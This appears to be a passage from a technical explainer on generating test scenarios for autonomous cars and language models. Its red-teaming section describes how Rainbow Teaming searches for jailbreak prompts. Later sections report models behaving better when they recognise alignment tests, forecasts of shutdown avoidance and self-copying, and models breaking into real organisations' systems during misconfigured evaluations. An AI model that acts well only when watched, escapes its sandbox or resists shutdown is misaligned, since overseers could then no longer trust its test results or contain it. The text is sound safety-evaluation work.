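**AuthSim** uses braking distances to keep other vehicles from attacking the tested car recklessly. It divides the road ahead of the car into three regions. In the danger region, the car cannot avoid a crash even if it immediately brakes as hard as possible. In the boundary region, it can avoid a crash only by reacting within 0.3 seconds and braking hard. In the safety region, gentle braking is enough. AuthSim uses reinforcement learning to train another vehicle to spend more time in the boundary region.

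Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios with each of several methods on a simulated three-lane highway. They counted a collision as valid if the tested car hit another vehicle, and invalid if another vehicle hit the tested car. AuthSim produced 287 collisions, of which 270 were valid. The next best method, which rewarded the other vehicle for a short time-to-collision, produced 290, of which 222 were valid.

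A test can produce a crash that the tested car could not have avoided. In AuthSim's lane-change crashes, the collision came an average of 0.75 seconds after the other vehicle began to cross the line, compared with 0.49 to 0.63 seconds for the other methods. After a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the tested car would have 0.45 seconds to brake and, at its maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², could slow down by only 1.8 m/s. Many of these crashes may therefore have been unavoidable by braking alone. Yang and colleagues treated longer times and distances as signs of authenticity, but did not check how often real drivers cut in like this.

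**Real-world crash grounding** (RCG) uses real accidents to define plausible danger. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes and kept 144, after removing those with unavoidable collisions, poor images or too little footage before the crash. They used software to estimate how each vehicle had moved, and trained a neural network on these crashes and everyday driving data to give similar kinds of safe or unsafe behaviour similar representations.

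To create a scenario, RCG generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle and keeps the 6 that come closest to the tested car. It then chooses the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. In the published examples, an existing method makes the other vehicle drive straight into the tested car, while RCG produces a close cut-in or a glancing collision.

Stoler and colleagues added RCG to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving agents on the results. The agents' average success rate over seven kinds of test rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, going from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL. Most of the improvement came from agents leaving the road less often. Training against more plausible opponents therefore seems to have made the agents less likely to overreact, but there is little evidence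 that it helped them avoid crashes. Success on difficult but unmodified real scenarios stayed at 36.5% with SEAL.

**ScenePilot** tries to measure avoidability directly. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for scenarios that are physically solvable but that the tested driver still fails. One part of their calculation compares the gap between two cars with the difference in their shortest stopping distances. If the car behind travels at 20 m/s, the car in front at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the difference is

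20²/(2 × 8) − 10²/(2 × 8) = 18.75 m.

With a smaller gap, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, so ScenePilot also checks whether the car has time to steer away. The result is a feasibility score, which is negative when no combination of braking and steering would avoid a collision. A second network learns to predict how likely the tested driver is to crash. While the scene remains feasible, ScenePilot trains the other vehicles to increase this risk. If the scene becomes infeasible or is about to, it trains them to restore feasibility instead.

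Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot in eight common traffic situations, such as left turns and lane changes, with three drivers trained by reinforcement learning. ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best alternative. It also had a lower share of physically infeasible moments before the crash.

However, these drivers were weak. Each observed only the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turning and whether there was a vehicle in front. On left turns, ScenePilot caused collisions in only 11–16% of runs with three stronger driving systems, though this was still more than the 0–9% for KING, an earlier method. The feasibility score also assumes instant reactions and perfect braking, so some scenarios it classes as solvable may be impossible for any real driver.

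None of these three methods estimates how often its scenarios would occur in the real world, so a collision rate of 89.3% measures how reliably the generator causes crashes and cannot be converted into crashes per million miles.

### Returning failures to training

A scenario in which the agent fails can be useful for training if a better policy could have avoided the failure, the agent could observe the information it needed, and the reward is correct in that situation. If a simulator bug caused the failure, the developer should fix the simulator.

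Repairing the tested system's code is sometimes the better remedy. Kim, Han and colleagues (*SafePlanner*, 2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests of the planning software in Baidu Apollo, an open-source automated driving system. They found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, which eliminated the resulting problems without apparent side effects. In a system with readable code, one correction can remove a whole class of failures, whereas retraining a neural network on examples may remove only some of them.

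Retraining can greatly reduce crashes on similar scenarios. Ruan and colleagues trained one of their drivers further on ScenePilot's scenarios from eight routes and tested it on two others. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. But they trained a separate version of the driver for each traffic situation, so the result does not show that one driver could learn all eight situations. For avoiding obstacles, ChatScene's scenarios worked better. Ruan and colleagues warn that training heavily on extreme scenarios can harm ordinary driving, so the developer should keep ordinary scenarios in the training data.

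Once the agent has trained on a scenario in which it failed, that scenario can no longer measure how safe the agent is. Suppose there are 100 different hazards, each of which causes a failure once in a million runs, for a total failure rate of 10 in 100,000. A search finds 40 of them and retraining fixes all 40. The agent now passes every scenario that the search found, but its true failure rate is still 6 in 100,000, and higher if the retraining introduced new failures.

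The developer therefore needs a test set that is not used to train the agent or to choose between versions of it. If the search has produced many near-copies of the same crash, setting aside random examples is not enough, and it is safer to set aside whole routes, road layouts or types of accident. The developer also needs to replace any test scenario used to decide what to fix.

The retrained agent also needs a new search, because the old search targeted the old policy's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems in parallel and looks for the most likely path on which one fails and the other does not. They used it to find near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system ACAS X was due to replace. A developer could compare an agent before and after retraining in the same way.

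The failure rate also has to be estimated again, with a sampler designed for the new policy. The old sampler concentrates on places where the old policy failed. If retraining has fixed those failures and created a weakness elsewhere, 1,000 runs with the old sampler could easily contain no failures, and the estimated failure rate would be zero.

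## Generating scenarios for language models

A scenario for a language model is everything that defines one episode, including the model's instructions, the documents it can read, the tools it can use, the people it deals with and the grader that scores the result. For a maths problem, this may be just a question and a program that checks the answer. For an office assistant, it could be a mailbox of invented messages, a payment tool, a simulated manager and a second language model that grades the assistant's conduct.

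Language models can easily write new scenarios, as they did for Craftax in the DiCode experiments. It is harder to decide which scenarios are worth using and to judge the results correctly.

### Why training favours tasks of middling success

Many developers train language models with group-based reinforcement learning. The model gives several answers to the same task, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

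Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

*ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light et al., 2026) shows that the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's success rate. This is twice the square root of learnability, so both peak when the model succeeds half the time.

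One method tries to measure improvement directly. A small language model, the curator, chooses problems from a large collection, and a larger model, the actor, trains on them. The algorithm measures how the update changed the probability of the answers the actor had given. Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 (without dividing by the standard deviation) and becomes 20% more likely, while a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes 10% less likely. The estimated improvement is (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5)/2 = 0.075. The curator learns to favour problems with high estimates, after a correction for how often it already chooses each one.

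The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. These were the best test scores within the first 100 training steps:

| Test | Uniform sampling | Aiming for 50% success | Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.7 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.7 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 83.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
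| AIME24 (harder competition maths) | 23.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Choosing problems that the model solves about half the time beat uniform sampling only on Countdown, so middling difficulty alone is not a reliable guide to what a model should practise. Actor-Curator did better on four of the five tests but lost to uniform sampling on MATH500. Its lead on AIME24 was two problems out of 30. The comparison also uses each method's best score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

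### A model that redesigns its own training

Actor-Curator uses existing problems. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model change the generator that produces the problems. In these problems, Qwen3-4B has to plan routes for several agents on a grid, avoiding holes and collisions. The generator has three settings for each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10: that size's share of the training data, the density of holes, and the share of tasks in which an agent has to wait for another to pass.

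After each round of training, the model receives a breakdown of its failures and proposes settings for the next 4,000 tasks. It trains only on tasks with two agents, and the final test uses three to five.

| Agents in the test | Valid plans, random settings | Valid plans, settings chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 18.7% |

The result depended heavily on what the model was told. Adding details of the training algorithm and its reward lowered the three-agent score to 38.8%, below the score for random settings. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the briefing and chose the one that scored best on the same test tasks, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic. The trained model also chose better settings than its untrained version, which reached 45.2% on three-agent tasks. This suggests that practicing a task can help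 a model diagnose its own weaknesses.

### Regret-based self-play

Open-ended requests, such as a request for advice, have no simple right answer. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, apply minimax regret to such requests with a method called eva. A "creator" proposes prompts and a "solver" learns to answer them:

1. The solver gives several answers to each prompt, and a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scores them.
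2. The creator estimates the solver's regret as the difference between the best and worst scores. An online version, which creates prompts continually during training, uses the best score minus the average.
3. It samples prompts in proportion to this estimate, and a language model rewrites them into new ones.
4. The solver trains on the new prompts, and the process repeats.

If three answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7. If they all score 0.3, it is 0, even if a much better answer exists. Like PAIRED's, this estimate partly measures inconsistency, and it cannot detect a weakness that affects every answer.

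Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests where the score is a win rate in comparisons with another model's answers. After one round of ordinary training, the model's win rate was 51.6%. These were the results of a second round:

| Prompts in the second round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| High-regret prompts, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, sampled uniformly | 57.5% |
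| New prompts, written mostly by people | 59.8% |
| Rewritten high-regret prompts (eva) | 60.1% |

Most of eva's gain came from rewriting the prompts, and choosing them by regret added another 2.6 points. With a different training algorithm, the online version raised the win rate from 52.6% to 62.4%.

The reward model stayed fixed throughout. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores may be wrong. The prompts also shifted towards maths and coding over successive rounds. This may be useful, but a developer should compare the new mix of prompts with what users ask.

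Training on a greater variety of environments can also lower performance. Zhu and colleagues tested agents that use images, comparing one model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models trained on one environment each. The model trained on the mixture performed 10.7% worse on average. When the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions of the same environments, the gap was only 1.3%.

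### How rare, costly failures drop out of training

Like learnability, group-based training gives little weight to rare failures. If a model handles a task correctly 98% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all eight answers in a group are correct, in which case the model learns nothing from them. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups contain no failure.

When a failure does appear, GRPO can hide how serious it is because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven answers receive a reward of 1 and one receives 0, the failure has an advantage of −2.65. If the failure instead receives −99, its advantage is still −2.65, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gap between the rewards. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, so a more severe failure still gets a more negative advantage.

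Actor-Curator multiplies each problem's estimated improvement by the problem's frequency in the evaluation data. Because its rewards also lie between 0 and 1, a problem that makes up one in a million cases counts for very little, however harmful a failure would be. This weighting is reasonable for raising an average maths score but not for preventing a catastrophe.

In the route-planning experiment, the model cut the share of the largest grids from an equal 12.5% of the training data to 5% and then 3%, because it was learning little from them. Performance still improved on the largest grids, where 32% of plans for three agents were valid, compared with 19% under random settings, probably because skills from smaller grids carried over. A developer can't rely on such carryover for a rare failure that requires its own kind of training experience.

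Once developers have found such failures, they can reserve part of the training for them and penalise them in a way that normalisation does not cancel out. Where the real situation is too dangerous to create, they can train on low-stakes versions and test how far the behaviour transfers, as in the risk-aversion experiments.

### Searching a grid of attacks

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. An automated search that keeps only the most effective attack tends to return many versions of the same attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with an archive like the one MADRID used to map a football agent's weaknesses.

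For safety tests, the archive is a 10-by-10 grid. One axis gives the type of harm, such as fraud or violence, and the other gives the style of attack, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a stored prompt at random, and a different cell to fill. It favours cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first for the new type of harm and then for the new style.
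3. The search discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. This removes about 24% of the rewritten prompts.
4. The tested model responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge, also a language model, compares this response with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The prompt that led to the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

The judge compares two responses instead of giving each a score, because language models agree with people more often on comparisons. A numerical score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher. To reduce bias from the order of the responses, the judge compares them several times in both orders and takes a majority vote.

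Moving prompts between cells is important because a trick that works for one type of harm may work for another after a small change, much as ACCEL's edits turn one useful maze into another. The search did worse when it started from scratch each time and when it only rewrote prompts within their own cells.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts produced unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Samvelyan reports that the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

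The 92% describes an archive of the search's best attacks, not how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Attacks often transferred between models, but unevenly. Prompts found with Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, 66% of the time, while prompts found with Mistral worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. In general, attacks transferred better from safer models to less safe ones, so a tester who looks for attacks only on a less safe model may learn little about a safer one.

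Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method for training. They ran 15 searches on Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them, and tested it on the prompts from the other three. The success rate of these unseen prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on general tests of maths and knowledge changed little. A new search on the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%.

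The gap between 0.3% and 39% shows why a retrained model needs a new search. The three held-out archives were new to the model, but they still targeted its old weaknesses.

### Automated auditors

Rainbow Teaming's scenarios are single messages. Some failures appear only over a longer episode, for example when an assistant finds evidence of fraud halfway through a task and has to decide whether to mention it. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model, the auditor, to create such episodes for another.

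A test begins with a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what to investigate. Suppose the seed is "find out whether the model hides a product defect when its manager wants to ship on time". The audit then proceeds in three stages:

1. **Building the environment.** The auditor invents a company, gives the tested model a role there and describes tools it can use, such as an email account and a database of test results.
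2. **Probing.** The auditor plays the manager and makes up the output of each tool. If the model reports the defect, the auditor can add pressure, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. **Scoring.** A judge reads the whole transcript and scores it on several qualities, such as deception. A person can then read the worst transcripts.

Bloom, which Anthropic released later the same year, is designed more for measurement. It starts with a description of a behaviour, such as flattering users who hold false beliefs, and works out what would count as an example. It then writes many scenarios that might prompt the behaviour, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appears. Testers can use Petri to explore many kinds of misconduct and Bloom to compare models on a single kind.

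The auditor has much the same job as a UED generator, and the seed restricts it to one region of the scenario space. But the judge's score measures bad conduct rather than regret, so an auditor that looks only for bad scores can create the equivalent of an unsolvable maze, such as a dilemma in which every choice harms someone. PAIRED's solution would work here too, because if a second model or a person can handle the same situation well, the failure reveals a weakness in the tested model.

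An auditor that adapts to each model also makes models harder to compare. If model A refuses early and model B keeps talking, the auditor will put B through more varied and more difficult situations. Using the same seeds for both reduces this difference but does not remove it. As with other searches, the share of bad transcripts does not measure how often a model fails in normal use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

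A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who send millions. Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure rate, but it requires a sampler that already favours queries that cause failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the riskiest queries in an ordinary sample.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both look safe in a single run can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the method uses this hidden difference:

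1. It draws a sample of queries from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use.
2. It measures each query's elicitation probability, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular dangerous answer directly.
3. It fits a line to the ten highest values, after a transformation that makes the extreme end of many distributions roughly straight.
4. It extends the line to predict the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

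Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. If the line is a good fit, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives one in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. In powers of ten, −log Q has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The forecasts are then:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Forecast for the riskiest query |
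|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

In this example, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the dangerous answer. But the forecast is that wider use will eventually include a query that produces it about once in every 15 attempts.

Many small risks can also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk of the worst query.

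### How well the forecasts held

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, as well as versions of both models from before safety training.

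Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

For safety, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample after the same transformation. The ordinary queries in the middle of the sample strongly influenced that curve but provided little information about the extremes.

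Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's full answers to a total of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They asked the model multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action. Jones and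 colleagues note that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

The method assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as real use. New kinds of customers break this assumption, as do attackers who change their approach after each refusal. The method also assumes that the extreme risks follow the same pattern as the largest risks in the sample. Suppose a phrase that triggers a failure appears in one query out of 10,000. A sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing no such query, and nothing in the other queries would reveal the problem. Forecasting can predict the growth of a risk that is already slightly visible in the sample, while a search such as Rainbow Teaming has some chance of finding a failure unrelated to the sampled risks.

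The experiments extended the forecasts by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but this is hard to check because measuring the true answer would require billions of queries.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a robot in a simulator, a language model might behave differently because its environment is simulated. Its training data includes discussions of AI testing, and generated scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial. For example, a company may have a generic name, an incriminating email may arrive at a convenient moment, or a database may contain only the files that the plot requires.

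In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. A good result in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

When models can recognise tests, comparisons between models can be distorted as well as single results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%. If its successor recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The successor appears four times as safe, although it behaves the same way in real situations.

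A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, so discarding the transcripts in which it mentions a test may not remove every such case. Discarding them may also skew the remaining scenarios, because the most dramatic ones are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. Building scenarios from real documents and conversations, with the private details removed, should leave fewer clues. The developer can check this by asking another model to tell the generated transcripts from real ones.

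Training on recognisable tests could make the problem worse, because the model could learn the proxy goal of behaving well when a scenario looks like a test, just as the mouse learned the goal of reaching the corner. Only a scenario that the model takes to be real distinguishes this goal from the intended one.

### Grader errors and repeated scenarios

Graders seem reliable when their agreement with people is measured on a typical set of transcripts. In Rainbow Teaming's tests, two people agreed 83% of the time on whether a response was unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, and Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, agreed with them 78% of the time. The tests used 100 pairs of prompts and responses, so they show little about unusual cases.

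In the same experiments, the measured success rate varied with the grader. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 harmful behaviours. Llama Guard counted 66 of the prompts as successful, while the benchmark's classifier counted 8. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automated grader classed every prompt in the archive as a successful attack, but a human expert put the rate at 80% to 94%, depending on the model.

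Even a small grader error rate is a serious problem when real failures are rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 10,000, and the grader catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. It will flag about 100 harmless transcripts and one real failure. People can check 101 transcripts, but a developer who reported the flagged share as the failure rate would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

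A search makes a grader's errors more common because it keeps whatever scores well. If the grader mistakes fictional violence for real threats, the archive may fill with fiction, much as a regret-seeking generator exploits a bug in a reward. Real failures that the grader misses are harder to notice because the search discards those scenarios. Testers can look for them by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed.

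Generators also produce repetitive output. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the similarity between prompts also rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means that they share nearly all their phrases. The search had found a few attacks that worked in almost any cell and copied them into many cells. The check compares each new prompt only with the one it came from, so two cells can still end up with similar prompts.

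*RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each archive cell hold several prompts. This keeps useful attacks that the original method would discard, though it does not guarantee that they differ in substance. Both versions search within a fixed set of categories, so they can fill all 100 cells and still miss a type of harm that is not listed.

### Keeping test scenarios sealed

A test scenario is sealed if nothing the model does in it can affect the outside world. Sealing is fairly simple when an auditor makes up the output of every tool, because a payment tool then moves no money and an email account sends no messages. Tests of coding or hacking usually need working computers, which can be connected to the outside world.

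In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The scenario space in such a test is larger than the developer intended, because it includes anything the model can reach through an open connection. Telling the model that everything is simulated does not help and may remove its reason to be careful.

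Automated generation increases this risk because it can create thousands of environments that no person has inspected, and it searches for those in which the model does something harmful. The safest arrangement is to block outside connections at the network level, so that isolation does not depend on the model's instructions or on the generator writing each scenario correctly. The environments should contain no working passwords for real services, and a separate system should stop the test if anything tries to connect to the outside. Before putting a capable model inside, the developer can test the isolation with a simple program that tries to get out.

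Sealing a test environment can make it less realistic. A computer with no internet access, or a website that never changes, is a clue that the situation is a test. Developers can reduce this problem by building detailed copies of the services a model would find in real use, but these take time to build and maintain. Where no convincing copy exists, an unrealistic test is still better than one that can harm people outside it.
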